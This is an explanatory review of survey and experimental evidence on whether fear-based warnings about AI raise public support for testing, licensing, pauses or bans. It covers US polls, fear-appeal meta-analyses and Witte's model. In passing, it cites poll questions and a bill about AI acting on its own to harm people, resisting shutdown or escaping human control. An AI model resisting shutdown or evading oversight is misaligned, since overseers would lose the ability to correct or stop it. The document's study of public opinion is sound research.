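# How framing AI risks with fear affects support for deployment restrictions

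## Fear appeals, deployment restrictions and public opinion on AI

People who want limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often argue for them by describing the harm it could do. In September 2026 Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic US senator, said that the country needed to "pump the brakes" until it had rules to stop AI "from doing grave harm", and called for mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Researchers disagree about whether such warnings win support for the rules or make people stop listening, and the effect may depend on who is speaking. Most of the direct evidence about AI is recent and American, and nearly all of it comes from surveys, which are a weaker guide than people's behavior.

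A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger to win support for a response to it. Psychologists have studied such messages since the 1950s, mostly in campaigns about health topics such as smoking and dental care. The term covers accurate warnings as well as exaggerated ones, so a doctor who tells a smoker about lung cancer is making a fear appeal.

Every fear appeal has three distinct parts: a danger, an emotion and a recommended response. In Van Hollen's statement the danger is "grave harm", which is vague, the response is testing and safeguards, and the emotion depends on the listener. A table of accident rates can describe a danger without frightening anyone, while a news story about an AI system breaking into a company's network can frighten people but recommend nothing. So when a warning changes someone's opinion, fear may not be the reason. The reader may have found the facts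 persuasive while staying calm, or may have just learned that a testing regime had been proposed. Researchers try to separate these explanations by asking people how worried they feel and by giving different groups different parts of the message. They pay special attention to the recommended response because one influential theory holds that fear backfires when people doubt that the response would work.

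### Kinds of deployment restriction

A deployment restriction is a rule that delays, sets conditions on or forbids the release or use of an AI system. One of the mildest is a testing requirement, which makes the developer evaluate a model, or let outsiders evaluate it, before releasing it. A licensing rule also requires a regulator's permission. Some rules allow a release but limit who may use the system. A pause forbids deployment until some condition is met, and a ban forbids it without any such condition.

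According to Common Dreams, a proposal in Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. It would also ban any "superintelligent" system able to surpass human cognition and resist shutdown. The proposal covers the development of AI as well as its release, and many poll questions also ask about development. Support for slowing development is only indirect evidence of what people think about release rules.

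US government policy on AI moved from a voluntary request to something close to a licence within weeks in 2026. An executive order of June 2 asked developers to share certain new models with the federal government up to 30 days before giving other partners access, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. On June 12 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, received an export control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It disabled both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government cited national security, and the directive covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Sobhan (2026), *US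 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by July 1.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to a licensing regime that is voluntary "in name only". In October the administration still had not published its framework, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

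According to Conner, the process began in April, when Anthropic announced that Mythos had powerful hacking abilities, and officials acted on that warning. None of this required a public campaign; public opinion is one of several routes to a restriction.

### Concern, support, action and compliance

Claims that a warning "worked" tend to conflate four outcomes. Concern is a judgement or feeling about a danger. Support for a policy is a preference about rules. Political action means acting on that preference by voting or by giving time or money, and compliance means obeying a rule once it exists.

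Concern about AI and support for regulating it can each occur without the other. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 US adult citizens in February and March 2026. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that, among those who expected AI's effect on the country to be "very positive", 43% still said the government had done too little to regulate it. These views are compatible, just as many people like flying and want aircraft inspected.

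People who worry about AI do not always want the strictest rule. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but only 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, similarly found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow development without stopping it.

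Action is harder to observe than opinion. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about 8 in 10 US adults call it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. The photograph with their story shows a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. It doesn't show how many people act on their views, but protesting takes much more time than answering a poll question.

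Companies are mostly the ones that must comply with restrictions on AI deployment. Anthropic switched off its models to comply with a directive, and OpenAI limited its launch in response to a request. Ordinary people comply with smaller rules, such as an employer's instruction to keep client files out of a chatbot. This makes the older research on health hard to apply to AI. Frightened smokers can reduce the risk themselves by quitting, but people who fear AI can only support rules that require someone else to test frontier models.

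### How survey experiments work

Polls can show that frightened people favour regulation. In Annenberg's figures, 83% of those who expected a "very negative" impact said that the government had done too little, 40 points more than among the most optimistic. This gap doesn't measure how much a message that turned optimists into pessimists would raise their support. Pessimists may differ from optimists in party, age or trust in business, and any of these could explain part of the gap. People who already favour regulation may also pay more attention to bad news about AI, which could make them more pessimistic.

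A survey experiment deals with this by assigning people to messages at random. Suppose a researcher recruits 2,000 people. A random half read an article about AI escaping human control, and the other half, the control group, read an unrelated article of the same length. Everyone then answers the same question about required testing. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should differ only by chance in party, age and any other trait. If 60% of the control group and 65% of the other group favour required testing, the best estimate is that the article raised support by 5 percentage points.

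That figure is a net effect. The article may have won over 5 people in every 100 and lost none, or won over 12 and repelled 7. Readers can't distinguish these cases from an average, so the figure doesn't resolve the dispute over whether fear persuades some people and alienates others. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference also has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 9 points.

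Many experiments use rating scales instead of yes-or-no questions, and researchers then often report a standardised effect, written *d*. It is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average:

*d* = (average with the message − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

If the averages on a seven-point scale are 5.3 and 5.0 and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d* is 0.2, a small effect by a common convention. When answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read the warning scores higher than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The same formula works for yes-or-no answers, whose standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share saying yes. The rise from 60% to 65% therefore gives a *d* of about 0.1.

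Random assignment makes an experiment's groups comparable with each other but not representative of the country, and many experimenters recruit from opt-in online panels, which anyone can join. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random, 3% agreed. An experiment on an opt-in panel may still estimate the effect of a message reasonably well, but the overall level of support it finds deserves little weight.

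The setting is artificial in other ways. Participants read an article that they might have skipped at home, and they usually answer questions about it minutes later. The control group has also heard about AI outside the experiment. In Annenberg's survey, 78% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, so an experiment run now estimates the effect of one more warning on people who have already heard several.

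### How worried Americans are now

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Sixty-four percent said that AI in the United States is developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties said too quickly, though Democrats said so more often. Pew had asked a similar question in February, with a "not sure" option. Sixteen percent chose that option, and 63% still said too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). Offering "not sure" can affect results, since Pew's Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that about a fifth of people choose it on some AI questions.

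Wording also matters for the survival figure. According to Roser, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Because the question asks only about what AI "could potentially" do, someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can truthfully answer "somewhat concerned". The 38% is therefore probably the better measure of real alarm.

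Roser compared five random-sample surveys to see whether Americans' general attitude to AI depended on the question asked. In all five, more Americans were negative than positive about AI. The margin varied a lot, partly because some pollsters offered a middle answer and many people chose it. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

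Concern about AI is high but has changed little since 2023. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through 2026 despite three more years of warnings. However, people who were already more concerned than excited could not report on this question that their worry had grown.

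The evidence above does not describe public opinion outside the United States and Britain. GovAI's literature review *What does the public think about AI?*, which centres on those two countries, cautions against generalising from its findings.

### The ceiling problem

In late 2026 most Americans already favour rules for AI, at least when the question is general. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that majorities of both parties prefer mandatory safety standards. This leaves little room for a warning to raise support, though how much depends on the question asked.

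| Poll | Answer | Share giving it | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Guardrails for AI are very or somewhat important | 91% | 9 points |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% | 14 points |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Guardrails for AI are very important | 74% | 26 points |
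| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 35 points |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% | 70 points |

Suppose a warning persuades one in ten of the people who do not yet support a rule. If support starts at 50%, it rises by 5 points, and an experimenter needs about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If support starts at 86%, the same warning raises it by only 1.4 points, and detecting the change takes more than 9,000 people in each group. Few survey experiments are that large. The effect is probably even harder to detect in practice, because the people still opposed at 86% are likely to be the hardest to persuade.

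When support for a rule is already high, researchers can make further increases easier to detect by asking about stricter rules, asking how strongly people hold their view, or mentioning a drawback of the rule. Mentioning a drawback does not always help, since Quinnipiac found 86% support even though its question mentioned slower development. Support at that level can rise only a little but can fall a lot, so an experiment with a popular rule can detect a backlash more easily than persuasion. If a frightening article fails to raise support for safety standards that nearly everyone already backs, that is weak evidence that fear does not persuade.

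## The case that frightening messages build support

Support for the strictest AI rules has the most room to grow, and the people who want those rules are often the most willing to alarm the public. They argue that slower development could delay useful products or help foreign rivals, and voters are unlikely to accept that to prevent a danger they don't feel. They also argue that if the danger is grave, an accurate description of it will be alarming, so a soothing one would mislead people and fail to persuade them.

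### The argument for blunt warnings

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI (2024) already aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, a stricter demand than the temporary stop that only 30% of Americans chose in Quinnipiac's poll. On the book's website, under the heading *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask, "If the alarm is not sounded now, then when?"

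In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that listeners pick up on social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of worrying about extinction encourages them to dismiss the worry. He sees no reason for shame, since Nobel laureates and the heads of AI labs say there is a real issue.

Soares also thinks a mild proposal undermines a severe warning. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for tougher rules. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. If people really believed everyone was going to die, Soares writes, a request for annual reports would look "fishy". He notes that Senator Ted Cruz attacked AI regulation for putting the United States behind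 China, and JD Vance for protecting established companies from new competitors. Both men were treating AI as an ordinary industry, which Soares takes as a sign that the extinction message hadn't reached them. A friend of his who helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares concedes that the bill's failure fits both explanations.

Soares's other evidence is the early response to the book. Of about seven national security professionals approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Most of the people approached who work in AI declined to comment, as did most of the elected officials, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would yet endorse it in public. Soares acknowledges that this evidence is partly filtered. It comes from people who agreed to look at the book and liked it, so it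 is weak evidence about the average voter, and praising the book does not commit anyone to supporting a halt.

Soares's advice is more about candour than fear. By courage he means stating the real worry, which someone could do calmly, and he accepts that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash. Most of the older research instead tests whether a more frightening message persuades better than a less frightening one.

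### What older experiments found

The best evidence that frightening messages persuade comes from *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones). It covers 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder message, a neutral one or none. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged these outcomes into one effect per sample.

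The average effect was *d* = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received the more frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. If support for a rule followed the same curve, an effect of that size would raise it from 50% to about 61%, which is a large change in politics.

| Samples | Average effect (*d*) | 95% interval | Number of samples |
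|---|---|---|---|
| Message said that the response works or is easy to carry out | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Message did not say this | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Message recommended a one-time act | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Message recommended a repeated act | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Message stressed both severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Message stressed severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
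| University students | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.43 | 145 |
| General population | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.29 | 45 |

Messages had about twice the effect when they included some assurance about the recommended response. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model predicts such a gap, but messages without the assurance still persuaded people on average. Messages recommending one-time acts, such as getting vaccinated, also had larger effects than those recommending habits, such as regular exercise. This is mildly encouraging for advocates of AI rules, because telling a pollster that you support a testing requirement is a one-time act that takes almost no effort. These comparisons are between different experiments, though, so something else about the vaccination studies could explain their larger effects.

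The results give less support to making a warning as frightening as possible. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison between highly and moderately frightening messages, the difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that adding fear beyond a certain level has no further effect, but the interval also includes a modest benefit or harm.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which frightening messages reliably backfired. The only negative average in their main tests, −0.11, was for messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that boosted their self-esteem, and its interval included zero. Results varied much more between individual samples, and in about 70 of the 248, people who received the more frightening message scored lower than the comparison group. Many of these samples were small, and chance would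 produce some negative results, but Tannenbaum and colleagues estimate that it explains only about 15% of the variation between samples. A particular campaign can therefore fail even though similar campaigns succeed on average.

Some of these failures come from vaccination research. Rossen, Hurlstone and Lawrence (2016), in *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, accept that fear appeals generally work, but describe an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which parents were shown either a dramatic story about a child with measles or a picture of one. Both made parents more afraid of the vaccine's side effects. Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017), in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, tested pictures of sick children and two other pro-vaccine messages on 120 students and concluded that such strategies often backfire, though the students were split into four groups, so only about 30 saw each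 message. A later and broader review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covers 54 articles and reports generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of those articles measured behaviour, and in that study a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

### Applying the results to AI policy

Most of this research is about personal health. Of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues could classify, 202 concerned health and 43 did not. The average effect was nearly the same, at 0.28 for the health samples and 0.31 for the others. It was 0.24 in the 13 samples about the environment or society, which are the closest to AI policy. So the effect does not seem limited to health. But even outside health, many of the messages asked people to change their own behavior, such as how they drove.

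Acting on a warning about smoking means giving up cigarettes, which gives smokers a reason to resist the message. Someone who accepts that AI is dangerous can support a rule whose direct costs fall on a few companies, so people might resist AI warnings less. But a smoker benefits directly from quitting, while one voter's support for a testing rule changes almost nothing. It is unclear which difference matters more, and experiments on smoking and dental care can't settle it.

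The people in the experiments were also unlike the electorate. Their average age was 23, and well over half of the samples consisted of university students. In the general population, the average effect was 0.14, less than half the figure for students. Tannenbaum and colleagues treat this as no difference because the two confidence intervals overlap slightly, but requiring no overlap is a strict test, and 0.14 is probably the better guide to a public campaign. An effect of that size would raise support from 50% to about 56% on the same bell curve. About 80% of the samples were measured on the same day they received the message, so the average mostly reflects immediate reactions.

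The results also do not establish that the messages persuaded people by frightening them. Researchers measured how frightened people felt in only 71 of the 248 samples. In those, the frightening messages raised fear by a large amount (*d* = 1.00), but they may also have aroused disgust or anger. Tannenbaum and colleagues could not test whether the source of a message mattered, because too few studies described it.

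One experiment in the collection suggests that an audience's existing knowledge can greatly change how well a warning works. In 1974 Smart and Fejer tested warnings about marijuana and about a fictional drug. The marijuana warnings had almost no effect on people's intentions, with a *d* of −0.05 among people who did not use it and −0.17 among people who did. The warning about the fictional drug had a *d* of 1.66. People had no existing opinions about that drug for the warning to overcome. Public opinion about AI was closer to that state a few years ago than it is now.

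### A survey at a Harvard book talk

Evidence about AI itself supports the same conclusion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching anonymous surveys before and after.

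Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the paper records each answer as the middle of its range, so the smallest possible increase from 50% was 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time and 6 gave a lower one.

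People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard "a little" about such arguments before, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, nobody raised it and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the counterarguments, though two people are too few to show a pattern.

The event had no control group, so the survey cannot separate the effect of Soares's warning from the effects of the discussion or of answering the same questions twice. Some people may have given a higher number because they had just spent an hour hearing that it should be high. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the least impressed were the most likely to skip the second, the true change was smaller. Soares spoke at the event and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an interest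 in the result. Experiments that randomly assign people to read frightening or hopeful articles about AI avoid several of these problems.

The audience was also unusual in that 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 YouGov poll. Afterwards 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. This suggests that a warning can strengthen a view people already hold. But the statement doesn't mention any restriction, so agreeing with it is closer to expressing concern than to supporting one.

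In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question that did not ask them to assume companies were unimpeded. To be accurate, a speaker therefore has to choose whose estimate to convey or explain that experts disagree. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses no such doubt. But even a 5% chance of extinction would alarm many people, so the case for blunt warnings does not depend on the higher figure.

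### Nuclear fear and *The Day After*

*The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack that devastates a small Kansas town, was a fear appeal about a technology that could destroy civilisation. More than 80 million Americans watched it when ABC broadcast it on November 20, 1983. David Craig, a television producer and professor at the University of Southern California, told GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) that the film reached a larger audience than news programmes about the arms race could. His book about the film is subtitled "How 'The Day After' Helped End the Cold War".

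Surveys from the time give little sign that the film changed the public's views on policy. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) used random nationwide telephone surveys from before and after the broadcast, and found that the film did not transform views of armaments or nuclear war. The study also examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups, and found no new movement against nuclear weapons. The one surprising change was a rally of support that helped President Ronald Reagan, whose arms build-up the antinuclear movement opposed.

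For *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), Schofield and Pavelchak interviewed people at home two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. After the broadcast, people thought more about nuclear war and rated their chances of surviving one lower. They were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film, but they had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent a war. Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not seen the film, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute partly to the publicity around it. The film's own effect is therefore hard to isolate, and other news in those weeks may have contributed.

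These findings are compatible because the film raised concern and intentions, which Schofield and Pavelchak measured, without shifting the policy views that Crossen and colleagues measured. One likely reason is that the film didn't recommend a response. Its makers said at first that they were taking no position on weapons policy, so viewers had to decide for themselves what would make them safer. Reagan saw the film before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed", according to Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*. He concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent". A supporter of disarmament could have concluded from the same scenes that the deterrent was the problem.

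Advocates of a pause in AI development face the same difficulty. According to MIRI, Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario about the dangers of advanced AI, and an interviewer then asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Soares was encouraged that Vance was discussing the real danger at all. But if people fear Chinese AI more than American AI, a more frightening account of AI's abilities may make them less willing to accept a pause.

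## The case that fear fails when people see no effective response

Vance's worry about China was a doubt about response efficacy, which is the belief that a proposed response would reduce a danger. Many psychologists think warnings do little when people have such doubts, and some think the warnings backfire. If these psychologists are right, advocates of AI rules should spend less time describing how terrible the danger is and more time explaining how the rules would reduce it.

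### Where the idea came from

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach compared lectures on dental hygiene that differed in how frightening they were. According to Simpson's *Appeal to fear in health care* (2017), the mildest lecture changed attitudes more than the most frightening one, and its effect held up better afterwards. Janis and Feshbach described several defensive reactions to alarming messages. People might stop paying attention, turn on the speaker and reject the arguments, forget the message later, lose interest in the subject or play the danger down.

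Janis went on to argue that fear is unpleasant and people want to end it. As *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* explains, he expected people to adopt a recommendation that seemed likely to relieve their fear and to ignore the threat if the recommendation seemed useless. He also expected persuasion to follow a curve that peaks at moderate fear, because too much fear would make people shut the message out. Allen and Witte (2004), in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, the French version of a review of more than 100 articles, found no such curve. But most experiments compare different people who received different messages. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, cite newer research that compared the same people at different levels of fear and did find a curve.

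Protection motivation theory, which R. W. Rogers proposed in 1975 and revised in 1983, gave fear only a small role. In this theory, people's reaction to a warning depends on four judgements: how bad the danger is, how likely it is to affect them, whether the recommended response would work, and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). A smoker who expects to get cancer and believes that quitting would prevent it, but can't imagine lasting a week without cigarettes, will probably keep smoking. Allen and Witte credit the theory with explaining when warnings succeed, but object that it doesn't explain when or how they fail.

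Howard Leventhal offered part of an explanation in 1970. He proposed that a warning can lead to danger control, in which people try to reduce the danger, or fear control, in which they try to reduce their fear. A smoker might quit, for example, or might stop reading about cancer. Leventhal did not specify what determines which response people have. In Kim Witte's extended parallel process model (1992), which combines Leventhal's idea with Rogers's, the response depends on perceived efficacy.

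### The model step by step

In Witte's model, a person who hears a warning first judges the threat. If the danger seems trivial or unlikely to affect them, they ignore the message. If it seems serious and relevant, they become frightened, and the fear motivates them to consider the recommended response.

They then judge efficacy, which means whether the response would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they engage in danger control, usually by doing what the message recommends. If they doubt either, they see no way to reduce the danger but are still afraid, so they try to reduce the fear. They may deny that the danger applies to them or avoid thinking about it. They may also show reactance, which is resistance to feeling pushed, and ignore the message because they decide that someone is trying to manipulate them.

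When a warning contains no information about efficacy, people rely on experience and earlier beliefs. This makes it risky to apply results from studies of smoking warnings to AI. Most smokers have heard many times that quitting protects their health, so a picture of a diseased lung can work without repeating that message. Far fewer people have a settled view on whether a release ban would stop a dangerous AI system.

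Suppose Congress is considering a ban on releasing AI systems that can break into computer networks unaided. A researcher writes four versions of an article about it. Two describe short internet outages, and two describe closed hospitals and a failed power grid. Within each pair, one article explains why the ban would work and the other explains why it would not. Witte's model predicts these reactions:

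| | Low efficacy: inspectors can't detect the ability, and foreign copies would soon appear | High efficacy: inspectors can detect the ability, and other countries have the same ban |
|---|---|---|
| **Low threat:** short internet outages | No reaction. The reader sees little to worry about and moves on. | No reaction. The reader never gets as far as asking whether the ban would work. |
| **High threat:** closed hospitals and a failed power grid | Fear control. The reader dismisses the article as hype, avoids the subject or resents the writer. | Danger control. The reader supports the ban. |

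### Additive effects and interactions

The table describes an interaction, meaning the effect of threat depends on the level of efficacy. If the effects were additive, the frightening article would raise support by the same amount whether or not readers thought the ban would work. The invented figures below show the percentage of readers who support the ban under three possible patterns.

| Article | Additive | Interaction without backfire | Interaction with backfire |
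|---|---|---|---|
| Low threat, low efficacy | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Low threat, high efficacy | 48 | 40 | 40 |
| High threat, low efficacy | 46 | 40 | 34 |
| High threat, high efficacy | 54 | 52 | 58 |

In every pattern, the frightening articles raise support by 6 points on average. In the additive pattern, they raise it by 6 points at both levels of efficacy. In the interaction without backfire, they raise it by 12 points when efficacy is high and have no effect when it is low. In the interaction with backfire, they raise it by 18 points when efficacy is high and lower it by 6 when efficacy is low. An experimenter who ignored efficacy would report the same 6-point effect each time, although the best advice to a campaigner would differ.

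Researchers often write the relationship as an equation:

support = *a* + *bT* + *cE* + *dTE*

Here *T* is 1 for a frightening article and 0 for a mild one, and *E* is 1 for high efficacy and 0 for low. The number *d* measures the interaction. It is 0 in the additive pattern, 12 in the interaction without backfire and 24 in the interaction with backfire. This *d* is unrelated to the standardised effect, which has the same letter.

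Even perfectly calm readers could respond to a worse danger by supporting a ban more only when they think it would work. The benefit of a ban is roughly the harm at stake multiplied by how much the ban reduces the chance of it, so a worse danger doesn't make a ban more worthwhile if the ban doesn't reduce that chance. This interaction is therefore not proof of fear control. A drop in support would be better evidence, as would signs that frightened readers had denied the danger or avoided thinking about it.

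Interactions are also hard to detect. With 500 readers for each article, the margin of error is about 4 points for the average effect of the frightening version and about 9 for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many people, which is one reason psychologists still disagree about whether the interaction exists.

### The dispute over the evidence

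Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, concluded that frightening messages change behaviour most when efficacy, the belief that one can respond effectively, is high, and produce the most defensive reactions when it is low. The results are correlations (*r*), which run from −1 to 1 and, when small, are about half the equivalent *d*. Stronger fear appeals increased defensive reactions (*r* = 0.20) slightly more than they changed attitudes (0.14), intentions (0.11) or behaviour (0.15).

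On persuasion, though, the review found no significant interaction between threat and efficacy. Each helped separately, as in the additive pattern. Allen and Witte warn against drawing a conclusion from this, and Bigsby and Albarracín point out weaknesses in the test. The test used a standard statistical method not adapted to meta-analysis, and it counted a message as high in efficacy whether it covered response efficacy, self-efficacy or both.

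Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, argued that most earlier studies could not test the theory. They included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour. In these, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). Witte's model predicts this interaction. Peters and colleagues recommended using threatening messages only after pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy.

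Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, applied similar standards and went further, concluding that the evidence does not support positive effects of fear appeals, which they think work only in rare circumstances. Some of the same researchers had already studied why campaigners keep using them. In *Reactions to threatening health messages* (ten Hoor, Peters and colleagues, 2012), people guessed how readers had reacted to health booklets in earlier experiments. They correctly guessed that the more threatening booklets had caused more anxiety. They also guessed that readers had rated those booklets more highly and seen the risk as greater, but the opposite had happened.

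The 2018 article drew seven published replies. In one of them, Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, separated two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that warnings without an efficacy message backfire, and the other is that they merely work less well. Brewer and colleagues compiled these average effects (*d*) from two earlier reviews:

| Review | Outcome | Studies | With efficacy message | Without efficacy message |
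|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Attitudes | 110 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Intentions | 161 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Behaviour | 70 | 0.43 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Peters and colleagues | Behaviour | 7 | 0.40 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Peters and colleagues | Behaviour | 6 | 0.31 | −0.31 (not significant) |

Brewer and colleagues read these figures as showing that warnings without efficacy messages do not backfire. That is a fair reading of the larger review but too confident for the smaller one, whose estimate of −0.31 from six experiments is compatible with either no effect or a substantial backfire. The row on attitudes is the most relevant to AI policy, since support for a rule is closer to an attitude than to a personal habit. In that row, warnings with an efficacy message had nearly three times the effect of warnings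 without one.

Brewer and colleagues also cite their own trial, which randomly assigned 2,149 American smokers to four weeks of either pictorial warnings on their cigarette packs or the existing US warnings. The pictorial warnings led more smokers to try to quit, and more to stop for at least a week. These warnings included no phone number for help with quitting and no other efficacy message. They appear to have worked by making smokers feel afraid, disgusted and sad, and they did not change how risky smokers thought smoking was.

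The trial shows that a frightening message can change real behaviour without mentioning efficacy. It does not show that efficacy is irrelevant, because the smokers may already have believed that quitting works and that they could do it. Another of the replies, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* (Malouff, 2018), disagrees with Kok and colleagues about how much self-efficacy smokers have. If smokers have plenty, the trial fits Witte's model well. A pack-a-day smoker also saw the warning about 600 times, always with a cigarette within reach, whereas someone taking a survey might read a single article about AI.

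Nobody in this debate recommends leaving out efficacy messages. Brewer and colleagues agree that the pack warnings would probably work better with a self-efficacy message and that fear appeals should include one whenever possible.

### Which kind of efficacy matters

For health campaigns, *Sixty years of fear appeal research* (Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues, 2014) concluded that it was especially important to raise self-efficacy, people's belief that they can carry out the recommended response. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, Bigsby and Albarracín instead found that fear appeals had a larger average effect when they assured people that the response works (0.35) than when they did not mention whether it works (0.18). Assuring people that they could carry out the response made no clear difference (0.29 with the assurance and 0.31 without). The evidence on self-efficacy is thin,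 however, because only one of the 84 papers they reviewed varied it separately from response efficacy.

Even messages that cast doubt on the response had a positive average effect of 0.23, which suggests that such messages don't generally backfire. But only 17 comparisons involved these messages, and some of the doubt was mild. One message told readers that they could still catch HIV while using a condom, but few people would conclude from this that condoms are useless.

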